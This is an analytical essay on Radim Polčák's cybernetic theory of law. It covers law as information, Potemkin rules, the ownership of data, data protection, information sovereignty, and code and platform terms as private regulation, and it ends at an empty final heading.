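# Radim Polčák's legal theory of technology, code and artificial intelligence

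## Law as an information system

Radim Polčák is a Czech legal theorist who works on the relation between law and information technology. He is professor of legal theory at Masaryk University in Brno and, according to the university's *prof. JUDr. Radim Polčák, Ph.D*, its vice-rector for development, legal affairs and information technology. He received a doctorate in commercial law in 2005, then moved into legal theory, becoming associate professor in 2012 and full professor in 2022. He also teaches internet law, intellectual property and energy law. He advised the European Commission on robotics and data protection for six months in 2017 and 2018, and has sat on the Czech government's Legislative Council since 2022. His main theoretical books are *Právo a evropská informační společnost* ("Law and the European Information Society", 2009) and *Internet a proměny práva* ("The Internet and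 the Metamorphoses of Law", 2012). He wrote *Information Sovereignty* (2017) with Dan Svantesson and is the lead author of a 988-page treatise on Czech information technology law, now in its second edition (2024).

Much of this work rests on the idea that law itself, and not just a database of statutes, is an information system. Polčák means that law consists of messages from the state to people, and that the purpose of these messages is to bring organisation into the life of each person and of society. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Polčák developed it at length in the 2009 book and condensed it in *Pět tichých minut za Viktorem Knappem* ("Five Silent Minutes for Viktor Knapp"; Polčák 2013), an essay in memory of the lawyer who brought cybernetics into Czechoslovak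 law.

### From entropy to law

Polčák's argument begins with the physical concept of entropy, the degree of disorder in a system, which tends to grow if the system is left alone. In 2009 he illustrated this with a glass of properly drawn beer, which loses its internal order as it goes flat and could be preserved for good only by freezing it to absolute zero. Living things seem to behave differently. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger, in his Dublin lectures *What Is Life?*, traced the difference to metabolism, through which an organism draws on outside resources to keep itself in order. Every organism eventually dies, but Polčák answers that life as a whole does not tend to die out, since it reproduces and adapts.

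Polčák overstates the physics when he writes that life is not subject to the second law of thermodynamics. An organism sheds heat and waste, which increase disorder in its surroundings by at least as much as the organism limits disorder within itself, so the law still holds. His argument needs only Wiener's weaker claim that order can grow for a time in local enclaves while the universe as a whole runs down. Polčák quoted that passage in *Právní reflexe pojmu informační společnosti* (2008).

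Wiener also thought that information allows living things to hold off disorder. He defined it as the measure of organisation, and hence as negative entropy, and he described machines, organisms and well-informed human societies in the same terms. In his 2009 book, Polčák grants that the laws of thermodynamics do not govern societies, but he follows Wiener in maintaining that information holds off disorder in them too. He says a society that produces and shares information adapts and survives, while one without it falls apart and loses out to its rivals. He gives no separate proof of this analogy, on which the rest of his theory depends.

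For Polčák, data are recorded signs that may inform, do nothing or cause disorder, depending on when, where and by whom they are used. Information is an increase in the organisation of a person or society, visible only by comparing that person's or society's state at different times. A message counts as information only if it has this effect. In 2013 Polčák remarked that, by this standard, much of television, new books and the formal sources of law is ballast or, worse, disinformation.

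Law needs one more distinction, because a statute does not describe the world. The Scottish philosopher David Hume held that no statement of what is the case yields, by logic alone, a conclusion about what ought to be done. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen built a theory of law on that gap. For Kelsen, a legal rule is valid because a higher rule authorises it, and so on up to a basic norm that lawyers must presuppose and that no fact of nature or morals can replace. In 2009 Polčák adopted Hume's division as a method, sorting messages into statements, which are true or false, and rules, which are valid or invalid. He thinks it is fairly easy to test whether a statement informs, because only a true one can. A true weather forecast, unlike a false one, helps people dress for the day. A rule's validity does not settle whether it informs, since a parliament can pass a valid rule that reduces nobody's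 disorder. One must look at the rule's content, and jurists have never agreed on a criterion for judging it. Polčák mentions morality, economic effect and, in Kelsen's case, formal validity itself.

He concludes from these premises that law exists to organise people and society, and that a statute which organises nothing is noise, even if parliament enacted it correctly. He therefore distinguishes organisation from regulation, which means only that an authority issues rules. A state can produce chaos by regulating, and a community may be well ordered without any authority.

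His best example in the 2009 book is the Czech Collection of Laws, the official gazette. Publication there made rules binding, but the gazette printed mostly amendments, in order of date. A few professionals could learn from it what was new, while an ordinary citizen could hardly work out what the law required. Another example is a 1997 decree that defines "cold sauce" down to the thickeners and emulsifiers. Polčák observes that painting, dance and film also organise people, but law has abandoned every means of expression except dry language, which leads to definitions like this one.

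### The cream cake

Whether a message counts as information or noise in practice can depend on the period over which its effects are judged. In a footnote to the 2013 essay, Polčák gives the example of the message that it is healthy to eat *rakvičky*, a Czech pastry with whipped cream whose name means "little coffins". In the short run the message increases the organisation of many people, because it makes them happy and happiness is surely part of being well organised. Over some years it becomes disinformation, since people who keep following it develop diabetes or obesity, or die early. Over a still longer period it may turn out to be information after all, if widespread diabetes prompted investment in medical research that led to useful discoveries, or if early deaths improved the country's age structure.

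Polčák tells this as a joke, but it weakens his theory. Only the length of observation changes, while the message and the facts stay the same, and nothing in the theory determines the right length. The example is also hard to reconcile with his 2009 book, in which truth was a necessary condition of information. "Cream cakes are healthy" is false however long one observes. If it can still inform, truth is no longer an easy test for statements, and they face the same difficulty as rules.

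Polčák also leaves open whether the organisation of the individual or that of society should prevail. He roughly equates the first with freedom and the second with solidarity, and says in 2013 that neither history nor present law shows which should come first. Individuals rather than societies invent things like light bulbs, but nobody invents anything without the support of a society.

### Knapp and the question of content

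Viktor Knapp was the first Czechoslovak lawyer to treat law as an information system. In his 1963 book *O možnosti použití kybernetických metod v právu* ("On the Possibility of Using Cybernetic Methods in Law"), he asked how far machines could process law. It was translated into Russian in 1965 and Italian in 1978. The book was a product of the political thaw. The legal philosopher Pavel Holländer recalls in his foreword to Polčák's 2009 book that official opinion had until then dismissed cybernetics as bourgeois pseudo-science.

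Knapp argued that a machine can handle a field only if its experts can state the necessary premises in a finite number of finite logical and mathematical formulas. He saw an objective obstacle where even a workable grasp of the matter depends on an unlimited or unforeseeable number of premises. In the social sciences, however, he thought the obstacle was mostly subjective, because scholars had not yet done the work but one day would. Polčák is less hopeful. He pointed out in 2009 that courts seldom meet statements that are simply true or false ("I am a faithful husband" is one of his examples), and that legal principles, unlike ideal norms, cannot be neatly divided into valid and invalid. He therefore thinks formal logic cannot be the main method of an information theory of law.

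Knapp expected law to grow simpler under communism until it withered away, and he saw logical checks on court statistics as a way to supervise "socialist legality". Polčák traces what followed in the 2009 book and in a chapter from the same year, *Informační teorie práva*. The justice ministries set up computing departments, and in the 1980s a Slovak official was still promising an automated system to carry out the party's resolutions, though it never came into general use. By 1988 Knapp had changed direction and was warning about personal data and about governments that might control courts through the courts' own computers, years before most lawyers took up either subject. Polčák gives him full credit for that but still condemns the discipline, because its practitioners had made a tool that would serve whoever controlled it and mistook its neutrality for a virtue.

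Knapp and Polčák disagree about whether legal informatics should concern itself with the content of law. Knapp rejected Wiener's comparison of society with a living organism, and thought that a cybernetics of all social control would absurdly absorb politics and the study of state and law. He therefore limited legal informatics to form, meaning how people make, process and communicate legal rules. Polčák concedes in 2013 that the discipline has no method for measuring content, that no software could let through only the good rules, and that the ministry that publishes the statutes has no mandate to improve them. But he argues that a human being runs the system, and that human beings have an intuitive ability, which he calls divine, to recognise a rule that flatly contradicts justice. In his view, whoever recognises such a rule has a duty to remove it, or at least to take no part in communicating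 and applying it. He draws this duty partly from the purpose of information technology and partly from Gustav Radbruch, the German jurist who argued after the Nazi period that extreme injustice can deprive a statute of its force. Polčák adds that he would not have had the courage to publish the argument before 1989.

This argument is persuasive in the extreme case, and the history of Czechoslovak legal informatics explains why Polčák insists on it. But it owes little to cybernetics, since Radbruch argued for the same duty without any theory of entropy.

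### Noise and silence

The essay also takes its form from Radbruch, whose *Five Minutes of Legal Philosophy* appeared in a Heidelberg newspaper in 1945. Each of Polčák's five "minutes" is a few short paragraphs long, and he puts the scholarly detail in very long footnotes. Four of the minutes keep to Knapp's subjects, and the fifth is about silence. The four cover law as an information system, technology in legal work, the limits of a machine that makes law, and rights over information, with a warning that the rules of online service providers may displace state law that no longer fits its purpose.

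Polčák writes that without information, silence is a tool of chaos, but that it has the opposite effect for a human being because it leaves room to think, and so to produce new information or judge what others have produced. He considers separating information from noise as valuable as creating it, and often more efficient. When copying a book cost as much as a fattened ox, people copied only what was clearly worth having. Publishing now costs almost nothing, so noise fills the silence. Lawyers in particular have enough legal rules but too little time to evaluate them. Polčák also softens his criticism of the new Czech Civil Code, which he had mocked for covering contracts over farmsteads well and contracts with Facebook not at all. He reasons that nobody in the country could write a truly modern code, so it was better to reuse old rules quietly than to add noise to the statute.

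This is attractive advice for lawyers but thin as a programme, because Polčák doesn't say who should decide what counts as noise, and his account of information includes no measure that such a person could use. It is also in tension with his 2008 argument that societies should build networks first and worry about the quality of content later, because nobody can foresee how people will use a technology. He claimed then that free communication produces equality, decency and solidarity by itself, so that every comment under a football report helps. By 2013 such comments look more like noise. In a footnote to the essay, he partly reconciles the two positions by arguing that wider channels can make up for undisciplined users, since real information then gets through despite the noise.

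### What the theory adds to moral criticism

Polčák admits in 2013 that nobody can express justice in a formula or objectively determine the organising effect of a message. Calling a statute noise may then be only another way of calling it bad. "Organisation" cannot simply mean order, since he accepts in the 2009 book that the simple, rigid legality of communism produces formal order, but still condemns it. The word has to include freedom, solidarity and decency, which are values that ordinary moral critics of law already use. Polčák also adopts Hume's division between facts and duties, so the fact that life resists entropy does not create a duty for the legislator. In *Právo a přirozenost informací*, Polčák (2011) argued that law has grounds of legitimacy outside itself and that intuition is a proper way to perceive it. This makes his position clear but gives a reader with different intuitions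 no reason to agree.

His defence rests on complexity. An anthill is far better organised than studying single ants would suggest, and justice may likewise be a property of the whole that no individual can grasp. We would then have to watch the whole over time. But people can observe an anthill from outside, which they can't do with their own society. When Polčák tried the method on the internet in 2009, he inferred that it was developing healthily because the numbers of users, services and sales were growing. Four years later, he called economic and demographic measures of social progress more or less ridiculous.

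The theory is more useful on communication, because it leads a critic to ask whether people can find and understand a rule, and whether they act differently once they know it. Researchers can study these questions, which a moralist who reads only the text of a statute will miss. The point is not wholly new, since, as Polčák notes, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller had already counted publication among the requirements of law's inner morality. It also falls within the formal matters to which Knapp wanted to confine the discipline. The theory helps less with content, though it does imply that a critic who talks of organisation ought at least to say whose organisation and over what period.

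Czech reviewers of the 2012 book had the same difficulty. Polčák argues there that technology changes the outward forms of law but not its foundations, because good law always goes back to a stable "root information". Hurdík (2013), in *Polčák R. Internet a proměny práva*, praised the book's range but objected that its appeal to intuition makes its conclusions hard to verify, though experience might at best confirm them later. He also regretted the absence of Hegel, whose method would have suggested that even good information, past a certain quantity, turns into entropy, which then gives rise to new information. And he doubted that free communication generally tends towards decency and solidarity. Hurdík taught at Polčák's faculty, which gives his objections some weight. Matejka (2013), in *Polčák, Radim*, welcomed Polčák as the scholar who had broken the silence in the field since Knapp's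 death, but called the hypothesis of unchanging law somewhat optimistic and expected some of the conclusions to need further testing and perhaps revision.

The bluntest doubt came from Hülle, who had worked with Polčák and wrote *Radim Polčák* for a journal that Polčák edited. Hülle thought the book was the best in Czech on information technology law that year or in the years before it. But as he read the later chapters, on jurisdiction, cybercrime, electronic contracts and other topics, he kept asking himself whether the forty pages of philosophy at the start had helped him understand them.

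## Legal rules that ignore how information works

Four years after the book that Hülle reviewed, Polčák applied its philosophy to the question of whether anyone can own information. Polčák (2016) argued in *Informace a data v právu* ("Information and Data in Law") that parts of copyright and data protection law rest on plainly false assumptions about information.

### The empress's command

According to legend, Grigory Potemkin, a minister and favourite of Catherine the Great, had fake villages built so that the empress would see contented, well-housed subjects when she toured impoverished Crimea in 1787. Whether or not the villages existed, Polčák is interested in the command behind them, which he words in two ways. "Everything must be done so that the subjects prosper" is a deontic statement, a rule about what someone ought to do, and officials can obey it even in a poor province. "The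 subjects must prosper" looks like an order but is an alethic statement, about what is or must be the case, and no official could make it true in the Crimea of the time. The empress could not watch her officials at work, so she judged them by how happy her subjects looked, and the officials could satisfy her only by staging that happiness. A Potemkin rule is a legal rule that people can only appear to obey, because it assumes something untrue about the world.

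Lawyers have an old maxim for such cases, *impossibilium nulla est obligatio*, which means that there is no obligation to do the impossible. Polčák renders it in casual Czech as "if I can't, I don't have to", but doubts how far it applies. Even if Crimea had produced enough wealth, greed would have driven the officials to steal it, and the maxim doesn't settle whether natural moral weakness counts as impossibility. He gives the example of public procurement. If contracts from which nobody steals were as rare as a statistical error, or if the average loss were 20%, applying the maxim consistently would leave only theft above the natural rate forbidden. Polčák sees that this would ruin law as an ideal, and he is tempted by strict positivism, which judges a rule's validity without asking whether people live up to it. But he leaves the doubt unresolved and turns to rules that rest on mistaken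 physics.

Polčák does not consider the objection that legal duties apply to individuals, and a statistic about officials as a group does not show that any one of them could not help stealing. Potemkin could not make Crimea rich, but he could have refrained from stealing. Polčák does not always distinguish rules that demand the impossible from rules that merely work badly. *Value Gap* (Collett, Polčák and colleagues, 2019), a later study of film piracy for two Czech ministries and the state film fund, sums up its method in the principle that what does not work in practice cannot be valid. This goes much further than the maxim, since it would invalidate a ban on stealing from public contracts wherever theft is common. The reader therefore has to check which kind of rule each of Polčák's examples involves.

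### What can be owned

The physical mistake, in Polčák's view, is to treat information as a thing. Because information in his cybernetic sense shows only over time, he concludes that it is a process, which nobody can hold still long enough to own. He explains the legal consequence using Knapp's distinction between the primary object of a legal relationship, which is human conduct, and its secondary object, which is the thing the relationship concerns, such as a house. Polčák redefines the primary object as the purpose of the whole relationship. In his account, information can be that purpose but never the secondary object.

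Data do exist at a given moment, but ownership suits them badly too. The owner of a house can possess it, use it, take its fruits, dispose of it or destroy it, but once data can multiply without limit, the law can sensibly govern only their use. Polčák allows an exception where someone has total technical control over the data, either because nobody can use them apart from their carrier or the service that makes them available, or because strong encryption means that using them requires a decryption procedure. Even then, he thinks it is enough to own the carrier or the decryption tool.

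In every other case he wants the law to grant rights to uses of data and to the benefits of those uses. Such a right can bind everyone (lawyers call this an absolute right) only if a statute creates it and specifies the uses it covers, as with copyright or trade secrets. Without such a statute, people must rely on contracts, which bind only the parties, such as a confidentiality clause in a researcher's employment contract. Producing or controlling data creates no right by itself. Polčák finds support in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), where the EU Court of Justice left an airline free to use a contract to restrict the reuse of a database that no statutory right protected.

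The article also drops the requirement that information be true, which the cream cake example had already put in doubt. Polčák now writes that truth often does harm and lies often help, for example in health or personal relationships. This means nobody can tell from data alone whether it will inform, so he asks lawyers to identify the effect that matters in each context, such as the effect on a person's reputation or income.

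### The actress, the films and the footer

Polčák's best illustration is a court case almost a century old, which he takes from a popular book by the Polish lawyer Jerzy Sawicki. An actress posed for mildly suggestive photographs in a prestigious society magazine. When the publisher licensed them to a much less prestigious men's magazine, she sued to protect her good name and won an order against publication. Only the place of publication had changed. As Polčák reads the case, the court forbade one use of the data because of its likely effect on her reputation. His theory allows the law to act on an effect before it happens, provided that the effect is not objectively improbable. The case fits this scheme very well, although it was decided before cybernetics existed. Polčák accepts that rights to use mostly developed in law without an understanding of what information is.

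A man convicted in Brno had made more than 400 copyrighted works, including films, available online, from which he demonstrably gained 7,810 crowns. The city court gave him a suspended sentence and ordered him to pay over 11 million crowns in damages. Collett and colleagues recount that the court calculated this figure by multiplying the number of downloads by the usual market price. The regional court upheld it. In October 2014 the Czech Supreme Court, in decision 5 Tdo 171/2014, rejected the calculation because no evidence supported the assumption that everyone who downloaded a film for free would otherwise have bought it. Polčák took this to mean that the Supreme Court had separated data (the copies) from information (the real effect of copying on somebody's income).

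That reads a good deal into the decision. Its headnote, reproduced in epravo.cz's *K problematice stanovení výše škody v případě počítačového pirátství*, sets the loss at what the rights holders would have earned by offering the same works legally, in a comparable way, to the same extent and at the same time. This is still an imaginary sale, though a more realistic one. epravo.cz's *Nelegální stahování autorských děl z pohledu trestního práva* puts the damage from one downloaded film at a few crowns. Collett and colleagues, including Polčák, also confine the ruling to criminal proceedings, where the prosecution must prove that the offence caused the loss. Civil courts may still award lump sums, and in 2017 the EU Court of Justice accepted a Polish rule that let rights holders claim double the licence fee without proving actual loss.

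Economic research supports Polčák's point that illegal copies do not replace sales one for one. A 2019 study by Zhuang Liu, which Collett and colleagues cite, estimated that without piracy, income from cinema tickets would rise by only about 2.7%, but income from DVDs by 36%. With estimates so far apart, a court may have good reason to prefer a fixed sum, and the report lists legal certainty among the advantages of lump sums. A legislator who adopts a lump sum need not be mistaken about nature, because everyone knows that the sum is a convention. It also spares the parties a calculation they could hardly make.

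Only the e-mail footer contains a plain mistake about physics. Some Czech law firms automatically add a footer asking anyone who receives a message by mistake to "return" it. Polčák points out that the recipient would have to find the exact traces of the message on a storage device, cut them out with scissors accurate to a single electron and deliver them to the sender. A sensible footer would ask the recipient not to use the message, to delete it and perhaps to let the sender know. But a footer is not a legal rule, and any recipient can guess what the firm means.

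### Copyright and the dispute with Telec

Polčák compares some institutions of copyright and data protection to compulsory exams for pig pilots, and the societies that collect royalties for authors to air traffic control for pigs. He thinks copyright works where it protects the author's exclusive right to use a work and profit from it, but produces absurdities where it tries to protect the work itself as an ideal object. His examples are the special protection of technical locks against copying, damages fixed by statute, and exceptions to exceptions. These may all be bad policy, but they are not Potemkin rules by his own definition, because people can refrain from breaking a lock and can pay a fixed sum.

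Polčák's opponent on this subject is Ivo Telec, a Czech scholar of intellectual property who sat on the commission that prepared the new Civil Code. Polčák reads a 2013 essay by Telec as calling information a thing. He labels Telec a proponent of "information feudalism" and says that lawyers who write this way deserve the ridicule they would get for claiming to possess magnetism, though he suspects Telec meant data.

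In *Vzácnost, jedinečnost a duševní vlastnictví* ("Scarcity, Uniqueness and Intellectual Property"), Telec (2014) likened demands for free sharing of films to the communist principle of distribution according to need. His main argument concerns scarcity. Some critics say that property exists to prevent conflict over scarce things, whereas anyone can copy a film without limit. Telec found this idea in a 2012 handbook that Polčák had co-written. He grants that copying is easy but replies that a work of art or science is scarce in another way, because it expresses a unique personality and could not be created twice. He adds that the author's labour and skill support a moral claim to its proceeds. In his view, new technology creates more opportunities for dishonest gain but does not change the principles of law.

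Telec's argument does not show that anyone can possess information, because a work may be unique in origin and still exist in a million copies. Cybernetics, in turn, cannot settle whether an author deserves to be paid. The statute supports Telec's use of the word "thing". Koukal's slides on virtual property, *Virtuální vlastnictví*, quote the Civil Code's definition of a thing as everything that differs from a person and serves people's needs. Lawyers use this label for things that may matter in private law, without implying anything about physics. In *Nový občanský zákoník ve společnosti sítí*, Telec accordingly classes domain names as intangible things, but denies that anyone has an absolute right to them unless a statute grants it. Polčák's rule for data is almost the same. He and Telec disagree about vocabulary and how much protection authors deserve, but rather little about how rights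 arise.

### The Data Act

Later EU legislation also avoids ownership. The Data Act of 2023, which has applied since September 2025, covers data from connected products such as cars and household appliances. *50 questions on Active Assisted Living technologies. Global edition* (2024) explains that the Act assigns no one ownership of non-personal data but gives users rights to access, use and share the data from their devices. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) describes these as non-exclusive rights that apply to any company that has the data, whether or not it dominates its market. The Act also regulates particular uses. In *DAOnt*, a project to make the Act machine-readable, Leyva-Sánchez, Linde and colleagues (2026) encoded its exception for trade secrets and its ban on competing with businesses by using data they have supplied to public bodies.

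All this is close to what Polčák recommended in 2016, but it does not confirm his reasons. In *Building a European Data Economy* (2017), the European Commission was still considering a "data producer's right", which would have let the owner or long-term user of a machine use its data and license others to do so. Polčák's theory does not rule out such a right, since it too would have been a statutory right to use data. His theory explains why "ownership" is a poor word for what people can have in data, but it does not help a legislator choose between exclusive control and open access, which was the choice the EU had to make.

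### Data protection and privacy

Polčák objects to data protection law because it applies to personal data as such, whether or not a particular use hurts anyone. He approves of privacy law because it focuses on effects, prohibiting uses of data that bring disorder into somebody's life. He sees data protection as a disguised form of property, in which consent to processing takes the place of sale. He would instead tie the rights to privacy, reputation or the public interest, and he finds this approach already present in some exceptions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. In a footnote he adds that data protection, unlike the older protection of privacy, does not work in practice, and cites an earlier article of his own.

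The property comparison is only partly fair, because consent is just one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows processing. There is also a strong case for keeping data protection and privacy as separate rights, as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does. Orla Lynskey argued in *Deconstructing Data Protection* (2014) that data protection covers more data than privacy does and gives people some counterweight to organisations that know far more about them than they know about the organisations. Germany's Constitutional Court gave a related reason in its 1983 census judgment, which said that no item of personal data is insignificant in itself once computers can combine records.

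Polčák's own premises support the German court. If the effect of data depends on how they are used, nobody can reliably separate harmless records from dangerous ones when collecting them. The actress knew which magazine wanted her photographs, but a person whose records pass through several companies may never learn which of them caused the harm. Rules on collection and storage, which apply before any effect is visible, are a reasonable response to this uncertainty. Polčák can still argue that these rules cost too much and prevent too little harm, but that is a claim about enforcement, and his article gives no figures for it.

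The EU Court of Justice moved partway towards Polčák's view in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the board should have told people about Deloitte. The Court held that coded data are not personal data for everybody, because their status depends on whether the holder has means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned. This resembles Polčák's view that the same signs can matter when one person holds them but not when another does.

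The Court departed from Polčák's view on the remaining points. It held that a personal opinion by nature relates to its author, so nobody needs to examine its content, purpose or effects to establish the link. It also held that the board's duty to inform people depended on whether the board could identify them when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could do so later. Polčák would base duties on effects, but this duty arises before any effects occur.

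### From persons to states

In *Information sovereignty* (2017), Polčák and Dan Svantesson, a specialist in internet jurisdiction, applied the argument to states. The chapter "Potemkin's laws" moves from "Commanding sunsets" to "Commanding data", and a later heading denies any direct link between territory and data. According to the page for the book on the website of its publisher, Edward Elgar, the premise is that information privacy is in essence comparable to information sovereignty. On this view, certain data belong to a state's identity, just as other data belong to a person's, and both states and people must keep control of their own data to remain sovereign. The phrase "control of data" is odd in this theory, because Polčák elsewhere argues that the law should focus on the effects of data rather than on the data themselves.

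The practical proposal concerns jurisdiction, meaning a state's power to make and apply law in a given matter. In a review that shares the book's title, *Information Sovereignty*, Keele (2018) illustrates the proposal with a theft of customer records from an international bank. The data centre is in the United Kingdom, the hackers are in China and work through computers in Thailand, and the victims of the resulting fraud live in the United States, France, Japan and Brazil. An object is in one country at a time, but information understood as a process can take place in several, so more than one state may have jurisdiction. Polčák and Svantesson require a substantial connection between the state and the matter, a legitimate interest of the state, and a reasonable balance between that interest and others. They also add investigative jurisdiction to the usual powers to legislate, judge and enforce.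 Keele suggests that the United States and China might both collect evidence in the bank example, even though the stolen data passed through a British data centre.

The book got a friendly reception but little scrutiny. Keele thought that the framework might extend to intellectual property and international finance, called the book theoretical and specialised, and noted that some readers might need only the journal articles in which parts of it had appeared. The information law scholars Lee Bygrave and Christopher Kuner praised it, Bygrave for its attack on territorial dogma, but in endorsements on Edward Elgar's sales page for the book. None of them pressed the obvious difficulty that all seven states in Keele's example could claim a connection and an interest, and that each would probably find its own claim reasonable.

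Legislators have since moved partly in the same direction. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 and the EU's regulation on electronic evidence, which has applied since August 2026, both let authorities demand data from a service provider wherever the data are stored. But their starting point is the state's power over a provider that has offices, representatives or customers within reach of its courts, rather than the book's balancing test.

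## Code, service providers and the limits of legislation

Under the American and European laws on electronic evidence, investigators go to the service provider because it can readily produce the data. Polčák had described this dependence on providers in 2009. When a court orders the transfer of a domain name, only the domain's administrator can carry out the order, since bailiffs and police officers lack the technical means. Whoever runs a system therefore has a power over its users that the state does not have. Polčák's account of this power begins with the work of the American constitutional lawyer Lawrence Lessig.

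Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), which he revised in 2006 as *Code: Version 2.0*, that law is only one of four constraints on behaviour, along with social norms, the market and the way the surroundings are built, which in a computer network means code. Polčák repeats Lessig's example of a bicycle, which the law protects as the owner's property but a lock protects much better. Code works like the lock, and in Polčák's reading it includes quotas, data formats and transfer protocols as well as programs.

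### A rule that nobody can break

Polčák uses the term "definition norm" for a rule built into a technical system that determines what its users can do. Whoever controls the system, and so sets these rules, is a "definition authority". These terms let him ask legal questions about Lessig's code: who made the rule, what entitles them to make it, and what happens when somebody breaks it. Telephone companies, software firms and online game operators are all definition authorities, and their rules form layers that depend on one another. Even the owner of a mailbox is one if they set a filter to delete messages from a persistent admirer.

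Polčák's main example is an online discussion forum. If a statute forbids vulgar abuse, a user can weigh the likely fine and post the insult anyway. Someone then has to complain, and an authority has to establish a breach and choose a penalty, which it may be unwilling or unable to do. The operator can instead install a filter with a list of vulgar words. The condition of this rule is that a listed word appears, and the consequence is that the comment disappears. There is no hearing or penalty, and the user never decides whether to obey. Polčák points out that the operator could just as easily put "freedom" or "democracy" on the list.

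A definition norm is the reverse of a Potemkin rule, which nobody can really obey. Only people with the skill to get round a definition norm can disobey it. Polčák calls them hackers, in the older, more respectful sense, and compares them to lawyers who know how to contest parking fines successfully and can therefore choose when to pay.

For this reason, law sometimes reinforces code. Publishers use technical locks to enforce their copyright, and the Czech Copyright Act forbids people to break the locks or to make and sell tools for breaking them. Polčák compares this to banning both magicians and the manufacture of magic wands.

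### Is code a norm at all?

Polčák argues that something nobody can disobey can still be called a norm. He draws on an interwar dispute between Kelsen and the Czech economist Karel Engliš over whether purposes belong to the world of facts or the world of norms. Both used the example of the heart. Kelsen held that calling circulation the purpose of the heartbeat only reverses the causal statement that blood circulates because the heart beats. Engliš replied that circulation is a purpose only because somebody wants it. Polčák thinks neither side won, but he borrows Engliš's test of whether somebody wants the thing in question. Somebody wanted the filter, and an identifiable authority made it. Users can also read about it in a manual instead of discovering it by trial and error. He concludes that the filter is a special kind of norm, which its maker wills but its users experience as a law of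 nature.

This test is too broad. Somebody also wanted the garden wall, but hardly anyone would call a wall a norm. Polčák partly answers this objection by arguing that a bicycle lock only exploits the laws of nature, whereas code creates the laws of its own environment. But a filter runs on a physical machine, so it exploits the laws of nature too. It differs from a wall in that its owner can change it more easily and precisely.

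Polčák's own premises create a further difficulty. Under Hume's division, a user whose comment vanishes has not learned what he ought to do. Polčák grants that for ordinary users causality replaces normativity. Later in the chapter he writes that code is addressed primarily to the computer, which carries out instructions without reflecting on them. If so, neither the user nor the computer has a duty, and only the maker's wish still resembles a norm. The English legal scholar Roger Brownsword, who calls this kind of control technological management, classes it as non-normative for much the same reason.

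Brownsword's classification seems better, because a definition norm is a fact that somebody intended. Polčák's label is still useful, since a user who thinks a deletion is a technical event may not ask who chose the list of words. But the law can hold an operator responsible for the list without calling the list a norm, just as it can hold a builder responsible for a wall.

### Gods who can be sued

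Polčák compares definition authorities to the gods in Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, who govern the forces of nature in overlapping territories and are often emotional or short-sighted. Neither can control people directly. Ovid's gods could not prevent blasphemy, but they could take away the blasphemer's speech. Similarly, a forum operator cannot stop people from insulting each other but can delete the comments or block the account.

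A state with jurisdiction over Poseidon would in effect control the seas. Unlike Poseidon, definition authorities are ordinary people and companies, so states do have jurisdiction over them. Polčák therefore ranks code below law, however effective the code may be. His example is ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. He thought its board's decisions often mattered more to the internet than those of the Czech government or the German parliament, although no statute or treaty had given it this power. But ICANN remained subject to the law of the United States, where it is based.

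Code can also enforce law by making a breach impossible, but Polčák thinks this works well only for simple rules. Legislators can leave gaps and vague words in a statute because judges will interpret them with reason and experience, but programmers have no such help. Polčák infers that the vaguer the legal rule, the more errors its translation into code will contain, and that the code will enforce these errors with perfect efficiency.

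This leads him to disagree with Lessig, who wrote that people can build cyberspace either to protect fundamental values or to let them disappear, with no middle way. Polčák answers that nobody can code such values. He relies on Kelsen, who argued that the classic formulas of justice are either empty or contradictory, and he likens anyone who attempts it to a blind surgeon, who at best will miss the patient. He adds that the attempt is unnecessary because real information carries basic values within it, and these values show in how the whole network develops.

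Both parts of this answer are less convincing now. Language models can apply a moderation policy written in ordinary prose, so a filter no longer needs a list of words, although somebody still has to write the policy. The claim that values need no deliberate protection rests on Polčák's definition of information as whatever organises, and it doesn't help a user whose network is full of noise. Polčák's more durable conclusion is that politicians should decide how many errors a society accepts in automated rules, and that neither lawyers nor programmers have the standing to do so.

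### Lex informatica

In 2009 Polčák was uneasy about how definition authorities acquire their power. Users confer it by choosing a service, and he wondered whether they were competent to choose. People who joined Facebook or Skype paid no money, but they often unknowingly put their personal integrity and even their freedom at the provider's disposal. By 2013 he was warning that if states fail to bring their rules on information into line with the legitimate purpose of those rules, the rules will fall out of use and private institutions will regulate the information society.

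Polčák uses the term *lex informatica* for the body of rules that providers make for their users through contracts and technical design. It grows wherever statutes do not fit daily dealings online. The Civil Code, for example, has no rules on contracts with Facebook, so the provider's own terms apply instead. Polčák notes the irony that Marx had predicted the withering away of state law in a rather different context. Knapp had even expected cybernetic methods to be useful in whatever replaced it. The chapter *Internet Legal Culture, Lex Informatica and (un)Desired Sovereignty of Lawyers* (2013) discusses law on the internet as an autonomous legal culture.

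Polčák argues that in a system with hundreds of millions of users, the provider alone defines the legal order, even though these contracts appear to rest on private choice. He cites CONSENT, an EU-funded research project, as evidence that users often accept extremely unfavourable terms, some of them unlawful, and mostly do not know what the terms contain. Users can seldom enforce their rights in court, so their only practical protection is the service's own complaint form. The provider can punish them by restricting their access to the service and others linked to it, including payments.

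Polčák's deeper objection concerns the values these rules serve. Radbruch held that law has three basic values, which Polčák gives as justice, certainty and efficiency. State law serves all three, with varying success, while providers' rules serve only efficiency. Polčák argues that economic efficiency always takes priority when the values seriously conflict, not that the terms of Google or Facebook are wholly unjust or uncertain. He concludes that the organising effect of such rules is missing "a full two thirds".

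The arithmetic is rhetorical and matters less than the translation of Radbruch's third value, *Zweckmäßigkeit*. The term means fitness for purpose, and Radbruch left the choice of purpose to politics. A company's economic efficiency is narrower, so providers' terms may fall short on this value too, which would make the warning stronger than Polčák's version. However, he does not show that the warning "always" holds. A provider that wants to keep its users has a commercial reason to be predictable and reasonably fair, at least where they can leave.

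State law has also proved less weak than he feared. Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required providers that host content to give reasons when they remove it and to take fundamental rights into account when they enforce their terms. All but the smallest platforms must also handle complaints and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement. These duties leave the provider's terms in place but add some of the justice and certainty that Polčák found missing.

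### The trouble with "self-regulation"

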